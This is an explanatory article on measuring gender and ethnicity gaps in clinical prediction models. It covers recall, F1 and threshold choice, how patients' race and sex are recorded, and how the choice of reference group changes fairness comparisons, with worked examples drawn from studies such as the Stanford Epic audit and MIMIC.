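# Gender and ethnicity gaps in clinical prediction models: measuring them with recall and F1

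## What clinical prediction models do and how their errors are counted

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. A model that estimates whether a tumour is malignant is diagnostic, and one that estimates whether a patient will die within a year is prognostic. Developers build both kinds with regression or machine learning. Medical journals contain many of these models, but few have done much for patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) names only a couple of exceptions, including FRAX, which estimates the risk of a bone fracture, and QRISK3, which estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Researchers usually report a model's performance as an average over all patients, which can hide poor performance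 for a particular group.

### One hospital's audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) tested the Epic End-of-Life Index at Stanford's hospital system. The index comes with Epic's medical records software and estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. The hospital wanted flags that would prompt advance care planning, a conversation about what care a seriously ill person wants. On a cancer ward, the paper compared the flags with the judgement of two oncologists, who said for each of their patients whether they would be surprised if that person died within a year. "No" counted as a positive. The 150 records, which included a few repeat stays by the same person, contained 105 positives, and the model flagged 28 of them, or 27%. Among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had listed as "Other", it flagged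 2 of 22 positives, and none of the 13 who were men. The share of positives flagged did not differ significantly between men and women overall.

A missed case and a false alarm harm people in different ways. On this ward, a missed patient may go without a conversation that could change where and how they die. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Californians preferred to die at home, while only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there. A false alarm means someone with years to live has the conversation early. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, a study of a similar model for patients with solid tumours, treats this as close to harmless because the flag leads only to a conversation and clinicians can still raise the subject with any patient.

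Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, are more concerned about mortality scores in intensive care, where the score affects more serious decisions. A missed patient stays at a lower level of care while deteriorating, perhaps until it is too late to help. A false alarm can lead to a premature talk about the goals of care, the use of an ICU bed that someone else needed, or more invasive treatment than the patient's condition warrants. For sepsis, a runaway response to infection, the difference in harm between the two errors is greater. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that each hour's delay in effective treatment of septic shock is associated with a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. A false alarm leads to unneeded antibiotics and blood draws, and it also wears out the staff, who start to ignore alerts.

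### From a patient's record to a risk score

The Epic index is among the simplest of these models. It takes 46 inputs from the record (age, sex, insurance status, two laboratory values, other illnesses, medications), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The developers set the weights by fitting them to data from past patients with known outcomes. Stanford's model, which the audit also tested, takes 13,189 inputs, mainly the tests and procedures doctors ordered during hospital stays in the past year. It passes them through a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

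Intensive care supplies denser data, with new measurements arriving all day. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 17,883 ICU stays, 2,152 of which ended in death. The network processes a patient's measurements in time order, updates a running summary as it goes, and converts the final summary into a risk of death. The team tested it on 4,400 stays held out of training, 494 of which ended in death. Testing on unseen patients matters because a large network can fit quirks of its training patients that may not occur in others.

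Other models use the notes that doctors and nurses write. A language model usually converts the notes to numbers first, and the fitting then goes much as before. *MIMIC-IF* (2021) lists early fairness studies that used notes, measurements or both to predict deaths, readmissions and length of stay. A newer approach skips the fitting and prompts a large language model for a prediction. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) put a patient's first-day ICU data into a prompt and had the model return a probability of death. Their preferred version adds a similar past patient for whom the model had been wrong, along with that patient's actual outcome.

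Counting a model's errors requires labels, which are records of whether each patient had the condition or outcome. Death is the clearest label, but Stanford would have had to wait a year or more for it, so it asked doctors what they expected instead. Doctors' expectations are an unreliable substitute. In 16 earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite, doctors' answers to the same kind of question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year.

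Researchers often take the label for an illness from billing codes, which hospital staff enter so that an insurer will pay. A code records a billed diagnosis, so a patient with an undiagnosed illness counts as healthy. Test results depend on the device, even though they seem more reliable than billing codes. Roy and colleagues describe a 2020 study of fingertip oxygen sensors in which dangerously low blood oxygen despite a normal reading was three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. A label based on those readings would count those patients as having normal oxygen.

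Labels that track the use of services have a similar flaw. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, points out that "received specialist palliative care" identifies the people who reached the service, when the developer wanted to identify those who needed it. The best-known case is a US model that used health-care costs to measure health need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less, and the model underestimated how ill they were. When researchers corrected the target, the share of Black patients among those flagged for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

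### From a risk score to a flag

Acting on a risk score requires a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and patients who score at or above it are flagged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that the choice of threshold reflects a judgement about how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a missed case. If surgeons perform advanced surgery on every woman whose estimated risk of ovarian cancer is at least 10%, they accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. In general, a threshold of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms per true case, which is 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for this operation. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the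 threshold should be chosen for medical reasons, and they object to the common practice of searching for the one that maximises some statistic.

Epic supplies two thresholds for its index, a low one of 0.15 to catch more cases and a high one of 0.45 so that most flags are right. Stanford used the high one on the cancer ward. By the arithmetic above, using 0.45 means accepting only about 1.2 false alarms per true case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary conversation. A higher threshold catches fewer cases in every group, and changing the threshold can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

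The audit had a second problem, separate from the threshold. The Epic scores were all from one day in June 2021, but the oncologists gave their answers between August 2021 and March 2022. Some scores were therefore nine months out of date, which is a long time in advanced cancer. This delay probably explains part of the low overall figure. It would explain the gap only if Hispanic patients' scores were more out of date than other patients', and the audit gives no evidence of that.

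### The four counts

Comparing the model's flags with the labels puts every patient in one of four categories. True positives (TP) are patients with the condition whom the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are patients with the condition whom it misses. False positives (FP) are patients without the condition whom it flags, and true negatives (TN) are patients without the condition whom it does not flag. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives example counts for 1,000 cases, which could describe a mortality model if the cases are patients and the condition is death within a year.

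| | Died within a year | Survived the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (TP) | 90 (FP) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (FN) | 810 (TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of those patients whom the model flags, TP / (TP + FN). The model flagged 80 of the 100 and missed 20, so its recall is 80%. Medical papers mostly call recall "sensitivity", and machine-learning papers often call it the "true positive rate". Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, TN / (TN + FP), which is 810 of 900, or 90%.

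Precision is the share of flagged patients who are positives, TP / (TP + FP). Medical papers call it the positive predictive value. In the table it is 80 of 170, or 47%. The model flags only a tenth of survivors, but survivors outnumber deaths nine to one, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. In terms of counts, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 160 / 270, or 0.59. The formula leaves out true negatives, and F1 changes with prevalence even when recall and specificity stay the same.

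Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 890 of 1,000, or 89%. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate on these patients but miss every death, which is a good reason to look at recall.

The Stanford counts are very different. The Epic index flagged 32 of the 150 patients, and 28 of those flags matched the doctors' answers, so precision was 88%. Specificity was 91%, but recall was 27% because the model missed most of the patients it was supposed to find. F1 was 56 / 137, or 0.41. For the Hispanic group, precision was 100% because both flags were right, but F1 was 0.17. Judged by precision alone, the model would seem to work best for Hispanic patients, even though it missed 20 of the 22 it should have flagged.

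Stanford's own model had the opposite tradeoff on the same ward. At a threshold of 0.25, it flagged 75% of patients and reached a recall of 89%, but its specificity was only 57%. Lu and colleagues warn that the comparison favours the model, because the doctors could see its flags and one of the two oncologists sometimes consulted them before answering.

Two other measures use the risk score directly and need no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 20% should turn out to be positives. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Roy and colleagues rank calibration first for ICU mortality scores, arguing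 that doctors there act on the risk score as well as the flag.

### The Boston data

Much of the research on gaps between groups uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. These records are published as MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of datasets that researchers can obtain for free, with patients' identities removed. The older MIMIC-III covers intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes MIMIC-IV, which contains measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV has 364,627 patients and 94,458 ICU stays from 2008 to 2022, according to *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, a heart-surgery study that used it. Sharing the same data lets research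 teams check each other's work, but a pattern found in many papers may still be specific to this hospital.

### When a difference is real

Some gaps run in the opposite direction from what the Stanford case suggests. Al Noman and colleagues refitted the last layers of their ICU network on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance, then measured a recall of 80.5% for Black patients and 74.7% for White patients. The figure for Black patients is based on only 41 deaths, though, and the order would have reversed if the network had missed three more of them.

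Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran a model for three months in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia, without showing its alerts to staff, to see how many emergencies, such as cardiac arrests, it would have caught in advance. It would have caught 73% of 99 emergencies. These occurred in only 62 patients, 29 of them White and 15 Black, so a few more misses among the Black patients would have lowered their recall considerably. The researchers compared recall between groups with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With so few patients, the test can easily miss a real gap.

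Even if a difference between groups is too large to be due to chance, its cause may still be unclear. Lu and colleagues could not tell whether the Epic index had underestimated the risk of the 13 Hispanic men or whether the doctors' answers were wrong, and no further calculation on the same 150 records would have told them. Interpreting any such difference therefore requires finding out whether it is real and, if so, what it means.

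## How patients are sorted into gender and ethnic groups

Every gap depends on how patients are grouped. In the Stanford audit, the group with the very low recall consisted of Hispanic patients of race "Other". If Lu and colleagues had grouped these patients with all other Hispanic patients, or with everyone of race "Other", recall could have been quite different, even with the same model and flags.

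### What the records hold

Sex refers to biological traits such as chromosomes and anatomy, and gender to a person's identity and social role. Hospital records seldom separate the two. The Boston data have a field named "gender", which the official MIMIC documentation page *patients table* defines as the patient's "genotypical sex". Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* that the documentation has no explanation of how patients were genotyped. They reviewed six public datasets of heart ultrasound scans and found that none accounted for transgender or other gender-diverse patients. A "gender gap" measured on data like these is a gap between the patients a hospital listed as male and those it listed as female.

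Race usually means a broad category such as Black, White or Asian, while ethnicity refers to shared origin, language or culture. Under the 1997 US federal standards, ethnicity meant only whether a person was Hispanic, and race was a separate question with five categories. A 2024 revision merged the two questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. In British health records, "ethnicity" covers both race and ethnicity.

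MIMIC-IV has a single "race" field that includes Hispanic among its values. The hospital records it at each admission, so the same patient can have different entries. Feeney and colleagues used each patient's most frequent entry. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), which used Stanford records, counted everyone with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and grouped the rest by race. That rule always counts a Black Hispanic patient as Hispanic, while in MIMIC-IV the same patient's group depends on which value the hospital entered.

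### Who fills in the field

Ideally, patients report their own race and ethnicity, but clerks have often inferred them from surname or appearance, according to Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*. Many staff find the question awkward to ask, and in one study they cite, 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk. When the information is missing, a statistical method may be used to estimate it. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes one that US researchers apply to people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The method combines census data on surnames and places of residence to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each category.

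Several studies have compared recorded race and ethnicity with what people report about themselves. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, gave the parents of 4,333 children at three Michigan health systems a form with the same categories as the hospital's software. Depending on the system, the records matched the parents' reports for 71% to 91% of children reported as Black and 33% to 81% of those reported as Hispanic. At least 97% of the children listed as Black had parents who also reported them as Black, so the records failed to identify Black children far more often than they mislabeled other children as Black.

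Recorded ethnicity is less accurate for smaller groups. In England, the Office for National Statistics compared health service records with the 2021 census and found more than 95% agreement for White British people, more than 82% for Indian people and more than 79% for Chinese people. Agreement was below 7% for Gypsy or Irish Traveller people, and the national hospital dataset had no category for them. Records are also less accurate for people of mixed heritage. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, a study of a children's emergency department, found that the records were wrong for all 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children, compared with 8 of 104 White children and 4 of 54 Black children.

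The largest comparison is *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), which linked the records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to answers that the patients, or someone in their household, had given the Census Bureau. The health records had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of patients overall, 35.2% of Asian patients and 17.7% of White patients. Among patients with an entry in both sources, the entries disagreed for 8.0%.

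Part of this comes from the forms. Most of the patients who were multiracial in the census but had a single race in their health record came from large practices that recorded no multiracial patients, which suggests that the practice's form allowed only one choice. Not all of the 8.0% is error, though. Ouyang and colleagues also compared two Census Bureau surveys that the same people had answered within a few years, and 5.1% of the answers disagreed. The questions and processing differed slightly, and some people describe themselves differently at different times.

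### What misrecording does to a gap

Suppose a model has a recall of 80% among 4,000 White positives and 60% among 1,000 Black positives, a gap of 20 points. If the hospital lists 200 of the Black positives, chosen at random, as White, measured recall falls to 79% for White patients and stays at 60% for Black patients, so the gap shrinks by only one point. If it instead lists 200 of the White positives as Black, measured recall for Black patients rises to 63% and the gap shrinks to about 17 points. The same number of errors distorts the gap more when they add patients from the larger group to the smaller one. In the Michigan records, very few of the children listed as Black belonged to another group, so random errors of this kind would barely change a gap for Black children. A gap for Hispanic children would be less reliable in the worst of the three systems, because parents confirmed only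 68% of the children listed there as Hispanic.

The Pacific Islander group in the study by Ouyang and colleagues is an extreme case. Of the roughly 12,700 patients whose health records listed them as Pacific Islander, about 10,400 had a different race or ethnicity in the census data. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common in Pacific Islander than in White patients when the team used the health records, and 5.5 points more common when it used the census answers. These are differences in diagnoses, but patients wrongly placed in a group would shrink a recall gap in the same way.

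Random errors in sorting patients between two groups shrink the measured gap between them. Errors related to illness or access to care can make the gap look larger or smaller. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, a study of severe illness in childbirth in Florida, found that misrecording led to an overestimate for American Indian and Alaska Native women across the state and an underestimate for Hispanic women within individual hospitals. In Scotland, poor ethnicity data hid a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among Gypsy and Traveller people, according to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*.

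### "Unknown", "Other" and "Asian"

The simplest way for analysts to handle patients of unknown ethnicity is to drop them, which is harmless only if those patients resemble the rest. In the Stanford records of the 2019 study, the small group of unknown race had a higher death rate, perhaps because some were too ill to answer questions. Dropping them removes deaths from the test data, including any that the model missed. Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in primary care, where White patients with a blank field had a diabetes rate of 7.1%, compared with 12.4% for those recorded as White.

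Another choice is to leave out small or vague categories. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025), which estimated hospital admission thresholds from the Boston data, omitted "Native American" patients because there were too few and "Other" because the label was not specific enough. Both reasons are fair, and figures for small groups are very uncertain, but the analysis then gives no results for those patients.

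Merging patients into "Other" keeps them in the data but makes the resulting figure hard to interpret. The Michigan records listed 358 children as "Other", but their parents chose "Other" for only 116, White for 91 and Black for 58. Feeney and colleagues checked the records of the "Other" group in one heart ultrasound dataset and found mostly Asian patients and patients with no entry. The group can also be large. In the ICU mortality test by Al Noman and colleagues, it accounted for 116 deaths, nearly three times as many as among Black patients, but a hospital could hardly act on a recall for "Other" without knowing who the patients are.

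Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested broad labels such as "Asian" in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. They used data from 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could choose either a broad category or a specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". They split four broad groups into 26 finer ones and measured how well models predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days.

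For each outcome, the team used four measures, including the share of positives missed (100% minus recall). In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, performance varied more among the finer groups within a broad group than among the four broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much. Small groups vary more by chance, so the team also reduced the broad groups to the average size of the finer ones, and the finer groups still varied more. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's scheme counts as White, were among the groups the model served badly. They needed admission less often than White patients overall, and the model missed a larger share of those who did need it.

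In 8 of 12 cases, at least one finer group differed significantly from its broad group in the share of positives missed. Most of the exceptions were in predicting death or intensive care, which occurred in only about 6% of visits, so there may have been too few positives to detect a difference. All the data came from one hospital, and the results might differ for Brazilians in another city.

Later work on a set of heart risk equations called PREVENT suggests that splitting broad ethnic groups is a check worth making, though it does not always reveal a problem. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, applied the basic version to 542,848 adults in Southern California. It overpredicted heart disease and stroke by 18% in Asian adults as a whole, by 39% in Korean adults and by 6% in Filipino adults, but underpredicted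 them by 14% in Pacific Islanders. Older datasets often put Asian people and Pacific Islanders in one category, which would let errors in opposite directions cancel out. However, the equations ranked patients by risk about equally well in most of these groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, also found that they performed well in separate Asian and Hispanic groups among 361,778 primary care patients.

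### Groups that combine gender and ethnicity

Each patient belongs to both a gender group and an ethnic group. Researchers call a combination of the two, such as Black women, an intersectional group. A model can perform poorly for an intersectional group even when its results look fine for each gender and each ethnic group separately. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of positives that a model flagged.

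| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Black | 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Both | 345 of 450 (77%) | 330 of 450 (73%) | 675 of 900 (75%) |

The model misses 40% of Black women with the condition and 25% of White women, although overall recall is the same for Black and White patients and only about 3 points lower for women than for men. In the ethnicity comparison, high recall among Black men offsets low recall among Black women. In the gender comparison, the large number of White women raises the average for women.

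*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) found a similar pattern in a real model that predicts strokes within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The recall gap was 1.8 points by race and 3.2 points by gender, but 9.4 points across combinations of race and gender.

Some widening is guaranteed when patients are split by both gender and ethnicity, because recall for each ethnic group is an average of the figures for its men and women. So the gap between the highest and lowest of the four combinations can never be smaller than the gap between Black and White patients. Souligne and Subbian compared the gap they found with the one they would expect if they assigned people to the combinations at random. The two gaps were about the same size, so the 9.4 points are weak evidence that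 the model fails any particular combination. Al Noman and colleagues also found wider differences when they split ICU patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance, but half of their 30 combinations had five deaths or fewer.

### Searching for badly served groups

All of these comparisons use groups defined in advance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the groups instead. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. A second, general-purpose model turned each image into a list of numbers describing its content. A clustering algorithm then grouped images that had similar numbers and similar predictions from the first network, producing 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images.

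Recall ranged from 10% to 98% across the groups formed by the algorithm, and from 39% to 60% across 17 groups based on recorded information, such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray. The difference is partly due to the algorithm using the network's own predictions to form its groups. The group with 98% recall consisted largely of images with high scores, so its recall was bound to be high. The network flagged almost every image in that group, and its specificity was 2%. The share of groups that differed significantly in recall was fairly similar, at 7 of 15 for the algorithm's groups and 6 of 17 for the others.

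The team then checked which recorded traits were unusually common in each group. The view from which the X-ray was taken had the strongest link, and tubes and other medical devices were also linked. Sex had a mild link with five groups, and the only ethnic category with a significant link was Pacific Islander, in one group. But when the team looked directly at Black patients, recall was 60%, against 47% overall, so this kind of search can miss an ethnic difference that a simple comparison would catch.

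Some groups had no clear explanation. Two contained many images with medical devices, yet recall was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The team could explain groups only by recorded traits, so a doctor would have to look through the images to find out what else sets such groups apart.

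## Recall gaps: measuring which patients a model misses

Once researchers have sorted patients into groups, they can compare how many cases a model misses in each. The usual measure is the recall gap, which is one group's recall minus another's:

TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two groups. In the Stanford audit, the Epic index had a recall of 9% for Hispanic patients of race "Other" and 31% for everyone else (26 of 83 positives), so the gap was −22 percentage points. The minus sign means the model missed a larger share of cases in group 1.

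### Equal recall, equal specificity and equal shares flagged

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a recall gap of zero "equal opportunity". In one of its examples, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In medicine, this means a model should flag the same share of ill patients in every group.

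A stricter condition, "equalized odds", requires equal specificity as well as equal recall. The specificity gap is TN₁ / (TN₁ + FP₁) − TN₂ / (TN₂ + FP₂). A model that flags nobody is useless but meets both conditions, because its recall is 0% and its specificity 100% in every group. A recall gap is therefore hard to interpret without each group's recall.

The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of patients the model flags, whether or not they are ill. It equals (TP₁ + FP₁) / N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂) / N₂, where N is the number of patients in each group. Researchers call a parity gap of zero "demographic parity". A perfectly accurate model cannot achieve it when prevalence differs between the groups.

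Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 100 positives in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and the model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both. It flags 170 patients in group 1 and 240 in group 2. The recall and specificity gaps are zero, but the parity gap, the difference in the share of patients flagged, is −7 points. A model that made no errors would have a parity gap of −10 points, and closing that gap would mean missing ill patients in group 2 or flagging healthy patients in group 1.

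*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* avoids demographic parity because admission rates in its data differed markedly between combinations of race, ethnicity and gender, so flagging an equal share of each group would have pushed predictions far from actual admissions. Hardt and colleagues also point out that a model can flag equal shares while choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in another, which can easily happen if it had few training examples from one of the groups.

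A model can also pass a parity test when its error rates differ between groups. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review, describes a study of four models that predicted readmission within 30 days of surgery for colorectal cancer. The study applied the four-fifths rule, a screening test from US employment law that signals a possible problem when the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable predictions falls outside roughly 0.80 to 1.25. The models passed for Black patients compared with White patients, although the shares of missed cases and false alarms differed significantly between racial groups. The data covered 112,077 patients, and in a sample that large even small differences can be statistically significant.

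The parity gap has the advantage that it can be computed without labels. Matos and colleagues suggest that such a measure might have exposed the problem earlier in the US model that used health-care costs to measure health need.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Studies of diagnosis usually put the recall gap first. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested models that read clinical notes. They expected hospitals to use such models mostly for diagnosis, where they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. For Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), who studied chest X-ray models in *CheXclusion*, the recall gap matters because it shows whether ill people in some groups are correctly diagnosed less often.

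False alarms matter more when a flag can harm the patient. In acute psychiatric care, staff who wrongly expect violence may restrict a patient unnecessarily. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* trained a model on the records of 17,703 patients to predict aggressive incidents. False alarms were more common for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men and for people the police had brought in.

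*Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, which presents a model for predicting violence among hospital patients with schizophrenia, takes the opposite view. It cites ethicists who consider missed cases the worse error even in this setting, because of the danger to staff and other patients.

Part of the disagreement is about whom the errors harm. A missed cancer harms the patient, but missing a violent patient mainly endangers other people, while a false alarm harms the patient who was flagged. In violence prediction, a recall gap is therefore weak evidence of which group the model treats worst, and a study that reports only recall would leave out the harm from false alarms.

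### More than two groups

Four groups form six pairs, each with its own recall gap. Researchers usually compare each group with a single reference instead, but they disagree about which reference to use. In this invented example, 1,000 patients have the condition, of whom 700 are White, 150 Black, 100 Hispanic and 50 Asian. The model flags 770 of them, so its overall recall is 77%. The gaps are in percentage points.

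| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Gap from the majority (White) | 0 | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| Gap from overall recall (77%) | +3 | −7 | −17 | +13 |
| Gap from the median group (75%) | +5 | −5 | −15 | +15 |
| Gap from the furthest group | +20 | −20 | −30 | +30 |

Tweedy and colleagues used White patients as the reference group for their children's intensive care model. Its recall for emergencies was 83% among White patients and 57% among Black patients, a gap of −26 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Measured against the overall recall of 73%, the gap would have been −16 points.

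Comparing a group's recall with overall recall understates the gap, because overall recall includes that group. Overall recall also depends most on the largest group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues instead compared each group with the median of the groups' recalls, so a large group counts no more than a small one.

Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group had the most different recall. They chose this as the cautious option because it gives the largest gap for each group. But for groups in the middle, a small difference in recall can determine whether the model seems to fail the group or favour it. If the best recall is 90% and the worst is 60%, a group at 74% is furthest from the best and gets a gap of −16 points, while a group at 76% is furthest from the worst and gets +16.

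Other rules reduce all the groups to one number, which makes models easier to compare but can change which one looks fairest. The next table compares the model above, labeled Model X, with two invented models for the same patients.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: White / Black / Hispanic / Asian | 80 / 70 / 60 / 90% | 60 / 60 / 50 / 60% | 95 / 80 / 70 / 90% |
| Largest gap from the majority | 20 | 10 | 25 |
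| Largest gap from overall recall | 17 | 9 | 20 |
| Best recall minus worst | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Worst recall | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Worst recall divided by best | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Model Y misses more cases in every group than model X or model Z, yet it looks fairest by every rule except worst-group recall. Model Z finds at least as many cases as model X in every group, but it looks less fair than X when each group's recall is compared with the majority group's or the overall recall.

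*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on models that predict how long patients survive, explains how training a model to do well on one of these rules can backfire. Training it to shrink differences between groups may lower its performance where it works well, which would produce something like model Y. Training it to raise the worst group's result may pass up large gains in other groups for a small one in that group. For example, a model with 61% recall in all four groups has a higher worst recall than one with 60% in one group and 90% in the other three.

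A ratio becomes unstable when the smallest rate is close to zero, while a difference depends on how high the rates are overall, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face recognition. Ratios can also rank models differently depending on whether they compare cases found or cases missed. By the recall ratio in the table, model Z is fairer than model X. But model X misses 40% of cases in its worst group and 10% in its best, a ratio of 4, while model Z misses 30% and 5%, a ratio of 6, so model X is fairer by the ratio of missed cases.

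The choice of rule depends on what a researcher wants to find out, so no calculation can settle it. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and sorted the measures by what they compare. Comparing pairs of groups shows how far the groups differ. Comparing a group with everyone, or with a privileged group, shows whether the model serves that group worse. A single number for all groups shows whether an attribute such as gender matters at all, but not which groups are affected.

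Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, recommend that researchers say whether they used raw scores, differences or ratios, how they combined them, and why. A table of recall and the number of positives for every group is better still, because readers can then combine the scores however they like. The table also protects against a problem with common single-number measures of the differences between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that these measures overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small, because chance alone makes the groups' results vary.

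### How the threshold changes the gap

These calculations all depend on which patients the model flags, which changes with the decision threshold. In this invented example, groups A and B each contain 100 positives, and the table shows how many from each group have risk scores in each range.

| Risk score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 20 | 35 |
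| 0.1 to just under 0.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 10 | 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 20 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 identifies 20 more positives in group A and 35 more in group B, which raises recall to 80% and 75% and shrinks the gap to 5 points. At 0.1, recall is 90% in group A and 95% in group B, so the gap reverses even though the model and its scores have not changed.

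The recall gap is zero at every threshold only if positives in both groups have the same distribution of scores. If the distributions differ, the gap can be zero at one threshold but not at another. Hardt and colleagues similarly point out that if the scores satisfy equalized odds, the flags satisfy it at every threshold.

Hardt and colleagues also show that a separate threshold for each group can remove a recall gap. If scores are evenly spread within each range, keeping 0.5 for group A and using about 0.39 for group B would give both groups a recall of 60%. But the model would then flag a patient who scores 0.45 in group B and not in group A. The hospital would also accept up to one false alarm per true case in group A and about 1.6 in group B.

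Real models show the same dependence on the threshold. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested models on 5,911 CT scans from a US screening trial. One model, Venkadesh21, estimates whether a lung nodule is cancerous. The team set one threshold to reach 90% recall overall and another to reach 90% specificity, and took a third, 0.06, from a screening protocol designed for a different risk calculator.

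| Threshold | Recall, White participants | Recall, Black participants | Gap (Black minus White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 (90% recall overall) | 90% | 82% | −8 points |
| 0.06 (screening protocol) | 89% | 75% | −14 points |
| 0.222 (90% specificity overall) | 69% | 39% | −30 points |

The figures for Black participants come from only 28 scans with cancer, so the size of each gap is uncertain. At the highest threshold, the 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values given the data) was about 20% to 60% for Black participants and 65% to 73% for White participants. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap at that threshold is probably real.

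The same team found a similar pattern in larger groups with Sybil, a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from the whole scan. The comparison included 244 scans with cancer from women and 337 from men. At the threshold that gave 90% recall overall, recall was 92% for women and 90% for men. At the threshold that gave 90% specificity, recall was 66% for women and 53% for men, so the gap grew from 2 points to 13. A hospital that set the threshold to limit false alarms would therefore see a much larger gap between the sexes than one that set it to catch nearly every cancer.

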